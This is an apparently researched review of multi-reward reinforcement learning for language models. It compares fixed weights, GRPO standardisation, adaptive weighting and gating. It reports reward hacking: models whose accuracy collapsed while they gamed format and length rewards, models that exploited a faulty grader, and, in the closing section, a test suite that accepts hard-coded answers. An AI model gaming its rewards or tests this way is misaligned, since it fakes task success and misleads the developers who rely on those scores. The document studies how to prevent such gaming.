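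Standardising also adds its own curve. According to Bay and Yearick, GRPO with large groups and pass/fail rewards in effect maximises 2 · arcsin √p, where p is the pass rate. The slope of this curve is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at a pass rate of 50%, 3.3 at 90% and 10 at 99%. If each reward is standardised separately, each gets this curve and so has increasing returns above a pass rate of 50%. The effect is weaker in small groups, because when nearly all responses pass, most groups contain only passes and give no training signal.

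Liu and colleagues also found that adjusting the reward weights was unreliable. Cutting the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference to how often a larger model, DeepSeek-R1-7B, exceeded the limit. Rewarding length only when the answer was correct, an earlier form of gating, had a larger effect. When the rewards were standardised separately, it raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of responses over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

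### Shifting weight to rewards that lag

*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, by Yu Yuan and colleagues, reports a collapse in accuracy with much milder secondary rewards. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with equally weighted rewards for accuracy, following the required format, and length. The length reward was full up to 2,800 tokens and fell to zero at 3,000. Between steps 35 and 40, accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, but the format and length rewards together rose from 1.19 to 1.88 out of 2, so the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3.

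A correct, well-formatted answer of reasonable length would have earned all three points, so the collapsed model was not close to the highest possible total. It had got stuck, as with the minimum, because short responses in the right format became so common that few groups contained a correct one to learn from.

The remedy that Yuan and colleagues propose changes the weights during training. It compares each reward's recent average with the mean of all the averages and, at the default setting, multiplies the reward's priority by

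ln(1 + e^(5d))

where d is how far the reward lags behind that mean. Suppose accuracy averages 0.2 and the other two rewards 0.95 each. From this factor alone, accuracy gets a weight of 2.5 and the others about 0.25 each. A wrong answer that meets both other requirements then earns 0.5 instead of 2, and a correct one that meets neither earns 2.5 instead of 1. Two further factors add weight to rewards that vary a lot relative to their average and to rewards that have stopped improving.

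This is a dynamic form of diminishing returns, because a reward's weight falls as its average rises. Unlike a curve applied to each response's score, it can affect pass/fail rewards, because an average pass rate can take any value between 0 and 1. At each step, the model still trains on an ordinary weighted sum. The table gives average scores out of 100 on three sets of mathematics problems.

| Weights used in training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
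|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed and equal | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Adaptive | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Fixed weights scored much higher on the total reward the designers had specified. The adaptive method produced a model that was better at mathematics only because it stopped optimising that total.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from diminishing returns. A simpler method that only gives more weight to low-scoring rewards reached 43.5% accuracy, well below the untrained model. When Yuan and colleagues removed the factor for lagging rewards from their method, accuracy fell only to 57.0%. But the factor for variable rewards also shifts weight away from saturated ones. For a pass/fail reward, the ratio of standard deviation to average falls from 2 at a pass rate of 20% to 0.23 at 95%.

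Changing the training algorithm recovered much of the loss, even with the same fixed weights. Accuracy was 54.3% under PPO and 52.5% under the method of Liu and colleagues. Adaptive weights added another three to five points in each case.

The damage from fixed weights also varied between tasks. Fixed weights raised the accuracy of an older model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, from 8.5% to 15.9%, and adaptive weights raised it to 18.6%. When a Llama model answered questions with citations, fixed weights favoured citation over correctness, and adaptive weights raised its correctness score from 37 to 66. On open-ended requests, where the rewards for helpfulness, correctness and coherence mostly rose together, the adaptive method gained less than a point overall.

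Most of these results come from single training runs. Yuan and colleagues tried twelve configurations, and the 60.7% came from the default, which scored highest. The other eleven scored between 54.5% and 59.1%. All of these are far above the score for fixed weights under GRPO, but the lowest is slightly below the untrained model's.

### Does someone have to name a main reward?

Unlike adaptive weighting, gating requires a main reward. Neither group tested the other's method, but the formulas suggest that adaptive weighting could fail when the lagging reward is a faulty one. It helped in mathematics because accuracy, the most important reward, was the one that lagged. In the faulty-grader experiment, the untrained Qwen3-1.7B gave correct answers 6.8% of the time and negative answers 0.7% of the time, so at the default settings the first update would give the faulty reward about three times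 the weight of correctness. The weight would shift back as negative answers became common, but perhaps too late, as happened with the constraint on brevity.

So the two findings are compatible. Shifting weight towards lagging rewards can help when every reward measures something worthwhile and the hardest one matters most, but it does not protect against gaming when the lagging reward is the one that can be gamed.

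Both results may also depend on rewards being pass/fail or close to it. With graded scores, a curve with diminishing returns can distinguish a balanced response from a lopsided one. *FACES* (2026), which trains models for emotional support conversations, compared four rules on a fixed set of candidate responses. Critical failures made up 2.4% of the top quarter under a linear sum, but none of it under a geometric mean, a gated rule or a rule based on the worst shortfall. The geometric mean, which has diminishing returns, did as well as gating, although no model was being trained to exploit the scores. GRPO can undo some of this benefit, because it favours the best response in a group even if all of them are poor. Under the gated rule, a critical failure had the highest advantage in 11.1% of groups, compared with 14.9% under the linear sum.

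Gating can also work with graded scores. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a search agent whose secondary rewards covered things like cost and redundant searches. Multiplying those rewards by a factor that grew with answer quality fixed a problem caused by a linear sum.

Li and colleagues chose their secondary rewards to be easy to exploit. Models trained only on correctness averaged 310 to 328 tokens, well above the 200-token limit, and no developer would deliberately reward negative answers. Commercial developers also use models larger than the study's largest, which had 30 billion parameters, and can adjust the rewards when something goes wrong. The experiments therefore show that accurate rewards can combine badly, but not how often this happens in commercial training.

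Gating also relies entirely on the main reward. If the main reward has an exploit, such as a test suite that accepts a hard-coded answer, a response that uses the exploit receives the secondary rewards as well. Li and colleagues try to pick a trustworthy main reward automatically. They train a separate copy of the model on each reward for 300 steps and choose the reward that moves the model least from its starting point, on the theory that exploits require unusual behaviour. This method picked correctness every time, and the secondary rewards moved the model between 3 and 23 times as far. But they acknowledge that a small movement doesn't prove that a reward measures what people want. A reward that almost every response already receives would also barely move the model, so this method could choose it as the main one.
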